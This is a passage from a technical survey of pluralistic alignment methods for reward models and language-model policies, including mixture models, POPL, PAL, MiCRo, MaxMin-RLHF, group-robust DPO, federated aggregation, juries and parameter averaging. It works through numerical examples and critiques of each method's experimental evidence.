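A mixture reward model can be used when a dataset records who made each choice but not which group they belong to. It assumes that the choices come from several hidden groups, each with its own reward function. Chakraborty and colleagues fit one with an algorithm called expectation-maximisation (EM). It starts with a fixed number of different reward models and assigns each person to the model that gives their choices the highest probability. It then refits each model to the comparisons from the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle.

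Take a person who has made three choices, and two equally common groups. The first group's reward model gives each of these choices a probability of 0.8, and the second group's gives each a probability of 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person belongs to the first group is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8^3}{0.5\times0.8^3+0.5\times0.3^3}=\frac{0.512}{0.512+0.027}\approx0.95$$

The usual, soft form of EM would weight this person's comparisons by 0.95 when refitting the first model and by 0.05 when refitting the second. Chakraborty and colleagues instead assign each person to a single group, so this person's comparisons are used only to refit the first model. This makes little difference at 95%, but after a single choice the probability is only 73%, and the person would still count fully towards the first group.

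Their rule also ignores the size of the groups. If the first group makes up 10% of the population, a person who makes one such choice has a 23% probability of belonging to it. The rule would still assign them to that group, because it depends only on which model makes the choice more likely.

In the experiments, GPT-4 simulated 60 users in two groups with different instructions about what to prefer. After the fourth iteration, the algorithm had placed every user in the correct group on all three datasets. This shows that the procedure can work, but the conditions were favourable. The groups were the same size, the researchers had told the algorithm that there were two of them, and users in the same group followed the same instruction.

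### Pareto Optimal Preference Learning

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), which works without information about who made each comparison or how many groups there are. Like DPL, POPL is designed for data with hidden context. But DPL predicts a separate distribution for each response, so it can show that opinion is divided on two responses but not whether the same people dislike both. POPL instead keeps a set of complete reward functions or policies, each with its own ranking of all the options.

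POPL treats every comparison as a separate objective. A candidate reward function passes a comparison if it ranks the two responses as the annotator did, and it is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate passes all the same comparisons and at least one more. To find such candidates, POPL uses lexicase selection, a method from evolutionary computing. It shuffles the comparisons and goes through them one at a time, discarding every candidate that fails the current one. If all the remaining candidates fail a comparison, it skips that comparison.

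For example, suppose one student prefers an answer with the grant information and another prefers the answer without it. A third comparison favours the correct application deadline over a wrong one. There are three candidates:

| Candidate | Grant information preferred | Omission preferred | Correct deadline preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
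| 3 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

If the shuffled order is deadline, omission, grant information, the deadline comparison removes candidate 3 and the omission comparison removes candidate 1, leaving candidate 2. If the order is grant information, omission, deadline, the grant information comparison removes candidate 2. Neither remaining candidate passes the omission comparison, so both stay, and the deadline comparison then removes candidate 3, leaving candidate 1. Candidate 1 wins whenever the grant information comparison comes before the omission comparison, and candidate 3 never wins.

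If four in five choices between the two answers favoured omission, candidate 1 would win a fifth of the time, so a minority's reward function can survive. POPL repeats the selection to fill a new set of candidates, adds random noise to their parameters and starts again. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of gradients is a limitation, and in the larger experiments they adjusted only the last layer of an already trained network.

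They prove that, without noise in the choices, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal. The reasoning is clearest for reward functions when every group has judged every pair. A group's true reward function agrees with all of its members' comparisons, and any other function that does so must rank the responses in the same way. If a group has left some pairs unjudged, another function could agree with all of that group's comparisons and also with other people's comparisons on the remaining pairs.

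A Pareto-optimal reward function need not match the preferences of any person or group. Suppose low-income users also prefer a warm tone, while high-income users prefer a brisk one. A function that favours grant information in a brisk tone is Pareto-optimal too, because no function can satisfy both groups on either issue. POPL may keep it even though neither group wants that combination. Ten such disagreements would produce 1,024 possible combinations. A developer therefore needs some comparisons from a person or group to pick the right function for them from the set.

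Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues did this in two control tasks with simulated groups. In Minigrid, a simple grid world, an agent had to reach a goal through one of two doors, and each group preferred a different door. POPL produced a policy for each group, while a baseline that repeatedly trained policies on the pooled comparisons produced a suitable policy for only one group. In Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, one group wanted slow, safe movements and the other wanted speed. Across ten runs, POPL's best policy for each group tended to outperform the baseline's, as did its best compromise between the groups.

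The language-model experiments reused the safety test from the DPL experiments. POPL's average reward favoured the harmful response in 17.6% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model and more for both DPL models. Scoring each response by the tenth percentile of POPL's reward functions reduced this to 15.0%. The risk-averse categorical model did slightly better, at 13.4%, but on 187 pairs the difference is only three errors. POPL's helpfulness accuracy was about 2 percentage points below the standard model's. These results make POPL a reasonable alternative to DPL, and it takes under an hour to apply to an existing reward model with 7 billion parameters. But the test involved two labelling criteria, so it doesn't show that POPL can recover groups of people.

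### People who fit more than one group

Assigning people outright to a group works badly for anyone whose preferences lie between two groups. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, instead describe each person as a mixture of $K$ prototypes. They build on the ideal point model from psychology, in which people prefer whichever option is closer to their ideal. Person $i$'s ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_K$:

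$$a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,p_k,\qquad w_{ik}\ge0,\quad\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}=1$$

The closer $y_1$ is to $a_i$ compared with $y_2$, the more likely this person is to prefer $y_1$. PAL learns a space in which these distances predict people's choices. If only length mattered, the prototypes might be answers of 50 and 250 words. Someone with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would then have an ideal length of 100 words and would prefer a 120-word answer to a 60-word one. A model that assigned them to the 50-word group would predict that they prefer the 60-word answer.

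PAL estimates the space, the prototypes and everyone's weights together during training. The weights are a simple case of representing a person as a vector. For a new person, PAL keeps the space and prototypes fixed and fits only the weights. This takes fewer comparisons than fitting a new reward model, though the number needed rises with the number of prototypes. In simulations, using several prototypes instead of one raised accuracy by 7 percentage points when people's preferences varied, but made predictions worse when there were too few comparisons per person.

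Chen and colleagues also tested PAL by adding disagreement to an existing dataset. They applied colour filters to pairs of generated images and created two groups of users who liked different colours. At the strongest setting, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a model with one shared preference.

*MiCRo* mixes reward functions by prompt instead of by person. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, model a choice as

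$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2)\big)$$

where a small network called a router sets the weights $f_k(x)$, which add up to 1. A request for a story might give more weight to a reward function that values creativity, and a medical question to one that values accuracy. Training needs only ordinary preference pairs, with no record of who made them, and an extra term in the loss discourages the router from relying on a single reward function.

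Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much higher the loss is for a single reward model than for one that is given the group behind each choice. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group prefer a response, the single model predicts 50%, with an average loss of 0.69, while a model given the group would have a loss of 0.50. Adding reward functions doesn't close this gap if their weights depend only on the prompt, because the prompt doesn't indicate which group the person belongs to.

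*MiCRo*'s second stage therefore gives the router some context, such as an instruction to judge answers by their scientific rigour. It uses about 50 labelled comparisons for each criterion and keeps the reward functions fixed. For each comparison, the algorithm multiplies each current weight $k$ by $p_k^{1/\tau}$, where $p_k$ is the probability that reward function $k$ gives to the observed choice and $\tau$ controls the size of the change. It rescales the results to add up to 1 and trains the router to predict these targets from the prompt and context. When $\tau=1$, this is the same calculation as in the EM example. If two weights start equal and their reward functions give the observed choice probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, the targets are 0.73 and 0.27.

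Shen and colleagues tested *MiCRo* on two datasets that compare responses by several criteria. The static mixture in the table uses the same weights for every prompt.

| Reward model | Accuracy on HelpSteer2 | Accuracy on RPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single reward | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Static mixture | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| *MiCRo* with context | 78.3% | 82.2% |

The gain of 16 percentage points on RPR overstates the benefit. To create disagreement, the researchers removed training pairs on which all criteria agreed, which seems to have made the single reward model unusually weak. A single model trained on a large general dataset scored 80.0% on the same test, and *MiCRo* trained on that dataset scored 81.1%. *MiCRo* also receives a description of the criterion, which the other two models do not. The result is still useful because it shows that a few hundred labelled examples can connect stated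 criteria to reward functions learned without them. But the "groups" are again criteria such as clarity and humour, and a real user may not state what they want.

### Choosing the groups

MaxMin-RLHF, PAL and *MiCRo* all require the designer to choose the number of groups or reward functions. Adding a group never makes the best possible fit to the training data worse, even up to one group per person, so that fit can't show how many to use. A better test is how well the model predicts new choices by the same people. In one of PAL's experiments, simulated users each had one of several interests, and accuracy approached 100% as the number of prototypes reached the true number of interests. The right number is much less clear with human annotators.

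Chen and colleagues applied PAL to comparisons of Reddit post summaries, using a dataset that identifies each annotator. Adding prototypes barely changed accuracy on new pairs, which was 59.3% with 1 prototype, 59.7% with 5 and 59.5% with 10. The model may have missed differences between annotators, but Chen and colleagues think it more likely that the annotators had similar preferences, because they followed a strict rubric and the researchers kept only those who agreed with them well enough. This filtering removes the disagreement that a mixture model is designed to find.

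Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, found slightly more encouraging results on the same source of data. They learned a short list of numbers to represent each of 21 annotators, used these to divide the annotators into two groups, and trained a reward model for each group. The two models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for one shared model. All three figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The study does not report the shared model's accuracy on each group, or results for randomly divided annotators, so the small gains may not come from the grouping.

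The similarities between annotators are weak evidence too. With eight numbers per person, the strongest similarities the researchers list were 0.80 and −0.88, on a scale from −1 to 1. Among 21 random lists of eight numbers, about two of the 210 pairs would be at least that similar or opposed. With 16 numbers per person, the highlighted similarities were weaker and involved different pairs of annotators. Shashidhar and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and it does not yet establish that these annotators form two groups.

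Even well-supported clusters may not match the groups a developer wants to protect. EM divides people in whatever way best predicts their choices. If the student-aid data contained many comparisons about tone and only a few about grants, a model with two groups would probably separate people who like warmth from those who like brevity. If tone preferences were unrelated to income, low-income users would make up 20% of each group, and both reward models would favour omission by 1.39, as the single reward model did. Grouping users by income label would avoid this problem but treat all low-income users as if they agreed about tone.

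Finally, one comparison per person is not enough to identify stable types. Suppose everyone has the same preferences and picks response A over response B 60% of the time. With two reward models, outright assignment can put everyone who chose A in one group and everyone who chose B in the other, so that each model fits its own members perfectly. But if the same people compare the responses again, the first group will choose A only 60% of the time, and the second will choose B only 40% of the time. The two models would predict 52% of the new choices correctly, while a single model that always predicted A would predict 60% correctly.

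## Training one model to serve several groups fairly

Knowing each group's rewards doesn't settle how one model should behave. A developer who wants a single policy for everyone still needs a welfare rule, which combines the groups' rewards into one objective. Suppose half of a city's residents mostly walk and the other half mostly drive. Asked about car-free streets, an assistant could recommend a broad expansion, an expansion with exemptions, or a small trial. The two groups value these answers as follows:

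| Answer | Walkers | Drivers | Sum | Product | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expansion | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Exemptions | 7 | 3 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| Trial | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

The sum favours broad expansion, the product favours exemptions, and the minimum favours the trial. Economists call these the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, place all three in one family. For $M$ groups with positive rewards $v_1,\dots,v_M$, welfare is

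$$W_\alpha(v)=\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is the average, which ranks answers in the same order as the sum. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them in the same order as the product, and as $\alpha$ falls towards $-\infty$ it approaches the minimum. Lower values of $\alpha$ give more weight to the worse-off groups. Exemptions rank first for any $\alpha$ between about −1.6 and 0.7, so a developer could favour that answer without committing to the product rule.

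Each $v_m$ is an average over all the policy's prompts and responses. A policy can therefore do well under the minimum rule by favouring walkers on some questions and drivers on others, without finding a compromise on any of them. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which half the population values responses A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, while the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The product and minimum rules both rank B, the compromise, above A and C. Pooled comparisons would hide this compromise. But a policy that chose A or C at random with equal probability would also give each group an average of 0.5, so neither rule would rank it below B.

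### Comparing rewards across groups

Every rule in this family compares one group's reward with another's, but preference pairs don't put those rewards on a common scale. The table below shows which answer each rule would choose after a change to the rewards in the car-free streets example. None of the changes affects how either group ranks the answers.

| Change to the rewards | Sum | Product | Minimum |
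| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Expansion | Exemptions | Trial |
| Add 12 for both groups | Expansion | Expansion | Trial |
| Add 5 for drivers | Expansion | Expansion | Exemptions |
| Multiply by 4 for drivers | Trial | Exemptions | Exemptions |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two additions do not change the probability of any choice, so preference pairs cannot determine which of the first three rows is right. Shirali and colleagues proved that weighted sums avoid this ambiguity.

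Multiplying the drivers' rewards by 4 would normally make their choices more consistent, so the data contain some information about scale. But that information is reliable only if a reward difference of 1 has the same effect on everyone's choices. If drivers answer carelessly, their estimated rewards shrink and they have less influence on the sum. Adding rewards requires a common unit, multiplying them requires a meaningful zero, and taking the minimum requires both.

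Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every group's reward to keep it positive. They acknowledge that the constant cancels out of every comparison and that a different constant might lead to a different policy. A developer could instead give the reference policy a reward of zero for every group. The minimum rule would then protect whichever group gained least from training, which seems fair only if the reference policy already served the groups equally well.

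### Guarantees from limited data

Zhong and colleagues prove guarantees for all three rules when the dataset records which group made each comparison. Like SharedRep-RLHF, their method assumes that each group's reward is a weighted combination of a few shared traits. It estimates all the groups' rewards together and works out a range of plausible values for each. It then scores every candidate policy by the lowest welfare that these ranges allow, and picks the policy with the highest score. Using the lowest welfare stops the method from choosing responses that look good only because the dataset has no comparisons involving them.

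With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(K^2+\frac{dK^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons from each group, $d$ is the number of features and $K$ is the number of shared traits. The factor $C^*$ is small if the comparisons cover the kinds of response the best policy gives. The group with the worst coverage determines its value, so one group that never judged such responses weakens the guarantee for everyone. "Best possible" here means the best policy that always gives the same response to the same prompt.

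The formula is the same for the sum, product and minimum, so in this setting protecting the worst-off group doesn't require more data than maximising the average. The choice between the rules is a question of values. The product rule also guarantees that no other policy could give one group much more without taking something from another. The minimum rule doesn't guarantee this, because it ranks rewards of (4, 4) and (4, 9) equally.

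The benefit of sharing traits is harder to judge from the formula. Ignoring constants, with 1,000 features and 5 traits, the bound improves on separate estimates only when there are about 180 groups or more. But the bound seems pessimistic, because the joint method lost less welfare than separate reward models in a simulation with 24 features, 3 traits and 24 groups, where the bound would imply no benefit. The joint method also outperformed a single pooled model, even when that model gave each group equal weight, so differences in how many comparisons each group supplied don't fully explain the pooled model's worse results.

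Zhong and colleagues also cover preferences that form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no reward function can represent. They average the groups' choice rates for each pair and then, as in Nash learning from human feedback, look for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats. This gives every group equal weight but no longer protects the worst-off one. All of these results assume honest feedback, but under the minimum rule a group has an incentive to appear worse off than it is.

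### The max-min objective

MaxMin-RLHF applies the minimum rule to a language model. Chakraborty and colleagues train the policy on

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. In each round, the algorithm scores the policy's responses with every group's reward model and finds the group with the lowest average. It then makes one PPO update using only that group's rewards. Once that group is no longer the worst off, the next update serves whichever group has taken its place.

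To find the group with the lowest average score, the algorithm has to compare scores from separately trained reward models, but Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the overall level of each model's scores. If all of one group's scores were 2 points too high, the algorithm could ignore that group indefinitely. Anyone using the method therefore has to decide which scores count as equal for two groups.

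The GPT-2 experiment with film reviews was an easy case because the group that wanted positive reviews and the group that wanted short ones hardly cared about each other's criterion. It shows that the algorithm can find a compromise in which no group gives up much, but not how it behaves when improving the results for one group makes them worse for another.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the users and judging the results. The table gives win rates against the original model, averaged over three datasets that each contain two groups with different preferences.

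| Training | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, A outnumbers B 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

When group B was a small minority, max-min training served it much better than a single reward did, without apparently harming group A. But the reward models for max-min training seem to have been trained on equal numbers of users from each group, so the fairest comparison is with a single reward trained on equal groups. In that comparison, max-min training's advantage for group B is only 4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with only 50 prompts per dataset. The results are better evidence that unbalanced data harm minorities than that max-min training outperforms a single reward trained on balanced data.

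### Group-robust DPO

MaxMin-RLHF needs a reward model for each group and then a reinforcement learning stage. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid both by applying the worst-group idea to the DPO loss. They call the general method GRPO, an abbreviation it shares with the unrelated group relative policy optimisation. The objective is

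$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;D_g)\;=\;\min_\pi\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_g\alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;D_g)$$

where $D_g$ contains group $g$'s preference pairs and the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the maximum over weights puts everything on the group with the highest loss. Writing the objective with weights lets training shift its attention gradually.

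Training alternates between the weights and the policy. The weights change according to

$$\alpha_g\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\alpha_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h}\alpha_{h}\,e^{\eta L_{h}}}$$

where $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.3, and the step size is 1. The exponentials are 2.46 and 1.35, so the new weights are about 0.65 and 0.35. The policy then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. If that step brings the losses to 0.6 and 0.5, the next weights are 0.67 and 0.33. A group's weight keeps growing for as long as its loss is above the other's.

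Each step of the main algorithm uses a single preference pair, and pairs from larger groups are drawn more often. To compensate, the algorithm divides the pair's loss and gradient by its group's share of the data, so a pair from a group with 10% of the data counts ten times. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the gap between the model's worst-group loss and the lowest achievable worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, so halving the gap takes four times as many steps. The proof covers training only the last layer of a language model.

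Using losses removes the ambiguity about the level of each group's rewards, because adding a constant to those rewards doesn't change the DPO loss. But a group can also have a high loss because its own members disagree. If they split 60–40 on every pair, no policy can bring the group's average loss below 0.67, whereas a group that splits 95–5 can reach 0.20. Training would keep shifting weight to the divided group, even once the policy fits that group's preferences as well as possible.

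Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2B with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They used the IPO loss instead of the DPO loss and compared the method with ordinary IPO. For each question, a country's most common answer was the chosen response and a random alternative was the rejected one. On average over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country, and a smaller gap between the best- and worst-served countries. It increased the weights of the two countries where the model was least accurate at the start.

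This is good evidence that the weights can help a model learn about groups that are difficult for it to learn. It is weak evidence about compromise, because each prompt began by naming the country whose opinion the model had to give, so the model could learn one answer for Nigeria and another for Japan. Similarly, Ramesh and colleagues prove that the ideal policy for their worst-group objective is the ordinary RLHF solution applied to each group separately. If the prompt names the group, serving one group better can make the model worse for another only because model capacity and training time are limited.

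The survey test also used only the most common answer from each country, which left out disagreement within the country. If 40% of Egyptians chose one option, 35% another and 25% a third, training would treat the first as Egypt's preference. The model might then be fair to five countries even though its training ignored the answers of 60% of Egyptians.

One of their simulations did require compromise, because two groups had opposite priorities and the policy could not tell which group it was serving. When the groups also differed in how easily their preferences could be learned, group-robust DPO gave the worst-off group better choices than ordinary DPO did. Group-robust IPO reduced the highest group loss but gave the worst-off group poorer choices than ordinary IPO did, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A lower loss for the worst-off group therefore doesn't guarantee better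 answers for it. When groups differed only in size, simply giving small groups more weight worked nearly as well.

Focusing on the worst group can also raise the average loss. Ramesh and colleagues therefore add a parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_g L_g+\chi\max_g L_g$$

The fixed weights $\mu_g$ set how much each group counts towards the average. Setting $\chi$ to 0 gives average performance, and setting it to 1 gives the worst-group objective. Suppose one policy has losses of 0.9 and 0.3 for two equally weighted groups, and another has losses of 0.70 and 0.65. The first has the lower average loss, 0.6 compared with 0.675, but the objective favours the second when $\chi$ is above about 0.27. With $\chi=0.5$ and two equally weighted groups, neither group's weight can fall below 0.25, however well the policy serves it. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to choose $\chi$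 for a particular application.

### Groups that keep their data private

MaxMin-RLHF and group-robust DPO both need every group's preference data in one place. Federated learning lets groups train a shared model without handing over their data. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) uses this approach to compare rules for combining the groups' rewards. A central server generates responses and sends them to the groups. Each group scores them locally and returns only the scores, which the server combines into one reward for a PPO update.

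The groups were countries in a Pew survey, and the model was Gemma-2B-it. In one task, the model predicted how a "typical group" would divide between the answers to a survey question. The prediction got a separate score for each country, based on how closely it matched opinions there. Unlike in the test by Ramesh and colleagues, the prompt did not name a country, so one prediction had to serve all of them.

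The best prediction depends on how the countries' scores are combined. Suppose 80% of people choose "yes" in two countries and 20% do in a third, and a country's score is 1 minus the distance between its own share and the prediction. Averaging the scores favours a prediction of 80%, which scores 1, 1 and 0.4. Taking the minimum favours 50%, which scores 0.7 in every country but matches no country's actual share. The server takes the minimum separately for each question, whereas MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's scores across all prompts and then takes the minimum. A model trained with the server's minimum therefore cannot make up for a country's low score on one question with a high score on another.

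Srewa and colleagues compared using the average, minimum or maximum of the groups' scores with an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups that have scored low in the past. They report that the adaptive rule was consistently fairer and that its alignment scores were competitive. Their fairness index for a question is $1/(1+c^2)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. The adaptive rule reached about 0.99 with some ways of scoring predictions, while a model trained only by supervised fine-tuning ranged from 0.83 to 0.98.

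These high values can hide large differences between groups. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give an index of 0.96, although one group does a third worse. Two equally low scores of 0.1 give a perfect index of 1. The adaptive rule also switches to plain averaging when the index reaches 0.9, which would happen even with scores of 0.9 and 0.5.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, refined the method and raised that threshold to 0.99. APPA keeps a running score $h_g$ for each group, made up of 80% of the previous value and 20% of the latest average reward. It then sets the weights and the combined reward as

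$$\alpha_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{k}e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}},\qquad R=\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g}e^{\alpha_g r_g}\right)$$

where $r_g$ is the group's reward for the current response and $N$ is the number of groups. If two groups have running scores of 0.8 and 0.6, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88. If their rewards for the current response are also 0.8 and 0.6, a small improvement for the lagging group raises the combined reward about 11 times as much as the same improvement for the other group. Averaging would treat the two improvements equally, and the minimum would ignore the better-off group.

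Only the weights protect lagging groups. APPA adapts an earlier formula in which a large negative $\alpha$ gives the minimum and a large positive one gives the maximum, but all of APPA's weights are positive. With many groups, each weight is usually small and the combined reward is close to an ordinary weighted sum, so APPA resembles group-robust DPO more than its formula suggests. Srewa and colleagues object that both MaxMin-RLHF and group-robust DPO concentrate each update on the single worst group. This is true of MaxMin-RLHF, but in the example above, group-robust DPO left a weight of 0.35 on the better-served group.

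Srewa and colleagues tested APPA on two opinion datasets, one comparing countries and one comparing demographic groups within the United States, using three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. In the best case, APPA improved alignment with the worst-served group by 28% over averaging. It also had higher overall alignment than the minimum rule in most configurations.

The tests were also indirect. A small model called PluralLLM predicts each group's opinions from a few of the group's survey answers, and these predictions provided both the rewards and the standard for evaluation. If the predictions for a group are wrong, a policy could score well while matching that group poorly. The tasks involved predicting or ranking survey answers, and nobody has yet shown the same gains for the advice and explanations that people ask chatbots for.

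### Matching a population's answers

A welfare rule usually leads the policy to favour one answer to each question. A developer can instead train the model to give each answer as often as people do. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with Llama-3.2 1B and survey questions from the Pew Research Center. The loss for a question $x$ is

$$-\sum_{y}P(y\mid x)\log Q(y\mid x)$$

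where $P$ is the share of people who gave each answer and $Q$ is the model's probability of giving it. The loss is lowest when the two match exactly. On one question, 53.8% of people called education spending a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, and the rest chose lower options. A model trained only on the most common answer would learn to say "top priority" every time, while Jo's loss teaches it to say so about 54% of the time.

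Jo measured the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's, where 0 is a perfect match. Training reduced this distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Adjusting the model's temperature, which makes all its answers more or less random, reduced it only to 0.17, because temperature cannot change which answer is most likely. So the training taught the model something about opinions, beyond making it less confident.

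Open-ended answers were harder. Jo also trained the model on *Family Feud*, a game show that asks 100 people to name, for example, something they read besides books. On about 30% of the questions, the original model produced no answer that any respondent had given. Training reduced this to 20% on new questions. It also had side effects, including making the model less creative on unrelated tasks. The model was small, and larger ones may be less affected, but developers would need to check.

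Matching a population also distributes help poorly. In the student-aid example, the model would mention the grant only 20% of the time, so most low-income students would still not hear about it.

### A jury of reward models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) keeps people's preferences separate until the model has to answer. It learns a reward model for each annotator as a weighted combination of shared reward functions. When a user sends a prompt, a language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of the annotators' reward models ranks them, and a voting rule selects the one the user sees. The jury still picks a single winner, but it votes separately on each prompt, and auditors can inspect the votes.

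The voting rule matters partly because language models often produce near-duplicates. Suppose 60 of 100 jurors prefer a warm tone and 40 prefer a brisk one, and they vote on two warm answers and one brisk answer. If the warm answers get 31 and 29 first-choice votes, the brisk answer wins under plurality voting with 40. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the answer with 29 votes and transfers those votes to the other warm answer. That answer then wins by 60 to 40. In general, adding a near-duplicate doesn't change the outcome under this rule.

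Freedman also wants the system to change as people's values do. Later, developers can ask new participants a few of the original questions and fit only their weights on the shared reward functions. This takes much less work than retraining. But the updated system can represent new values only if they are mixtures of the old reward functions, so it might miss a concern that nobody had when the system was built.

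Freedman tested the jury approach with simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, who gave different weights to moral concerns such as care, equality and authority. Changing the jury's members or the voting rule could substantially change the outcome. A jury makes it easier to see and change who is represented, but a developer still has to decide who that is. The jury can also choose only from the answers that the language model proposes.

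### The "Hidden Consensus" objection

Choosing one winner can also discard answers that most people would accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, including Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. Either year can be a reasonable answer, but a training target that keeps only one treats the other as a mistake.

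Twenty Malaysian participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. Each prompt had three judges, who could accept as many of the responses as they liked. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority support, meaning that two or more judges accepted them. Picking only the most accepted response on those prompts would therefore discard another response with majority support. The response in position C won on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

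The 79% figure is weaker evidence of cultural disagreement than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The figure shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but not that the answers reflect different cultural perspectives. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that, because some gave coherent local or practical grounds for accepting an answer that did not win. Ties are also common with three judges per prompt, so the tie-breaking rule could affect how often each response won.

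Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and RLHF doesn't have to discard every response except the winner. A reward model scores all the responses, and with a high enough KL weight the policy still gives those that score nearly as well as the winner. The objection applies most directly to a policy that always gives its highest-scoring answer, and it applies to the minimum rule as much as to the sum. It is also less serious when everyone accepts the winning answer. For example, a good response about Malaysian independence could explain both dates.

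Asking people which answers are acceptable could also help with comparing groups, because it shows whether a group dislikes both responses in a pair or would be happy with either, which a preference between the two does not. A developer could then look for an answer that every group accepts before trading one group's reward against another's. But people may have different standards for what is acceptable, as many of the annotators studied by Yeh and colleagues did.

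## Representing a person's preferences as numbers

A single policy has to compromise when people want different answers to the same prompt. A personalised reward model avoids this because its score depends on the person as well as the prompt and response. The model therefore needs a description of each person, and the simplest is a list of weights on named qualities, such as 80% brevity and 20% detail.

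### Mixing models by stated weights

Suppose a developer has one reward function for brevity and another for detail. They could train a policy on the weighted sum of the two, but each new set of weights would then need its own training run. *Rewarded Soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) mixes trained models instead. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the same starting model on each reward, then averages the copies' parameters:

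$$\theta(w)=\sum_j w_j\,\theta_j$$

Here $\theta_j$ contains the parameters of the copy trained on quality $j$, and $w_j$ is the person's weight on that quality. If a parameter is 1.0 in the brevity model and 2.0 in the detail model, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give an average of 1.2. Someone with other weights gets a different average without further training.

Averaging parameters doesn't necessarily average behaviour, because a network's outputs are not a linear function of its parameters. But the solution to the RLHF objective gives some reason to expect a decent approximation. If the weights add up to 1 and all the models use the same KL weight, the exact policy for the weighted reward is

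$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_j \pi_j(y\mid x)^{w_j}$$

where $\pi_j$ is the policy trained on quality $j$. If the brevity model gives a short answer 90% of the time and the detail model does so 20% of the time, this mixture gives it about 81% of the time. Averaged parameters come close to the exact policy when fine-tuning has moved the models only a short way, so that log-probabilities change almost linearly with the parameters.

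*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods need predefined reward functions and people who state their preferences explicitly. Few people could say whether they want 80% brevity or 60%, and the developer may not have defined rewards for some of the qualities they care about.

### Learning the qualities from comparisons

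Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, learns the qualities as well as the weights. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes much the same approach. Both write person $i$'s reward as a weighted sum of $K$ base reward functions that everyone shares:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}w_{ij}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

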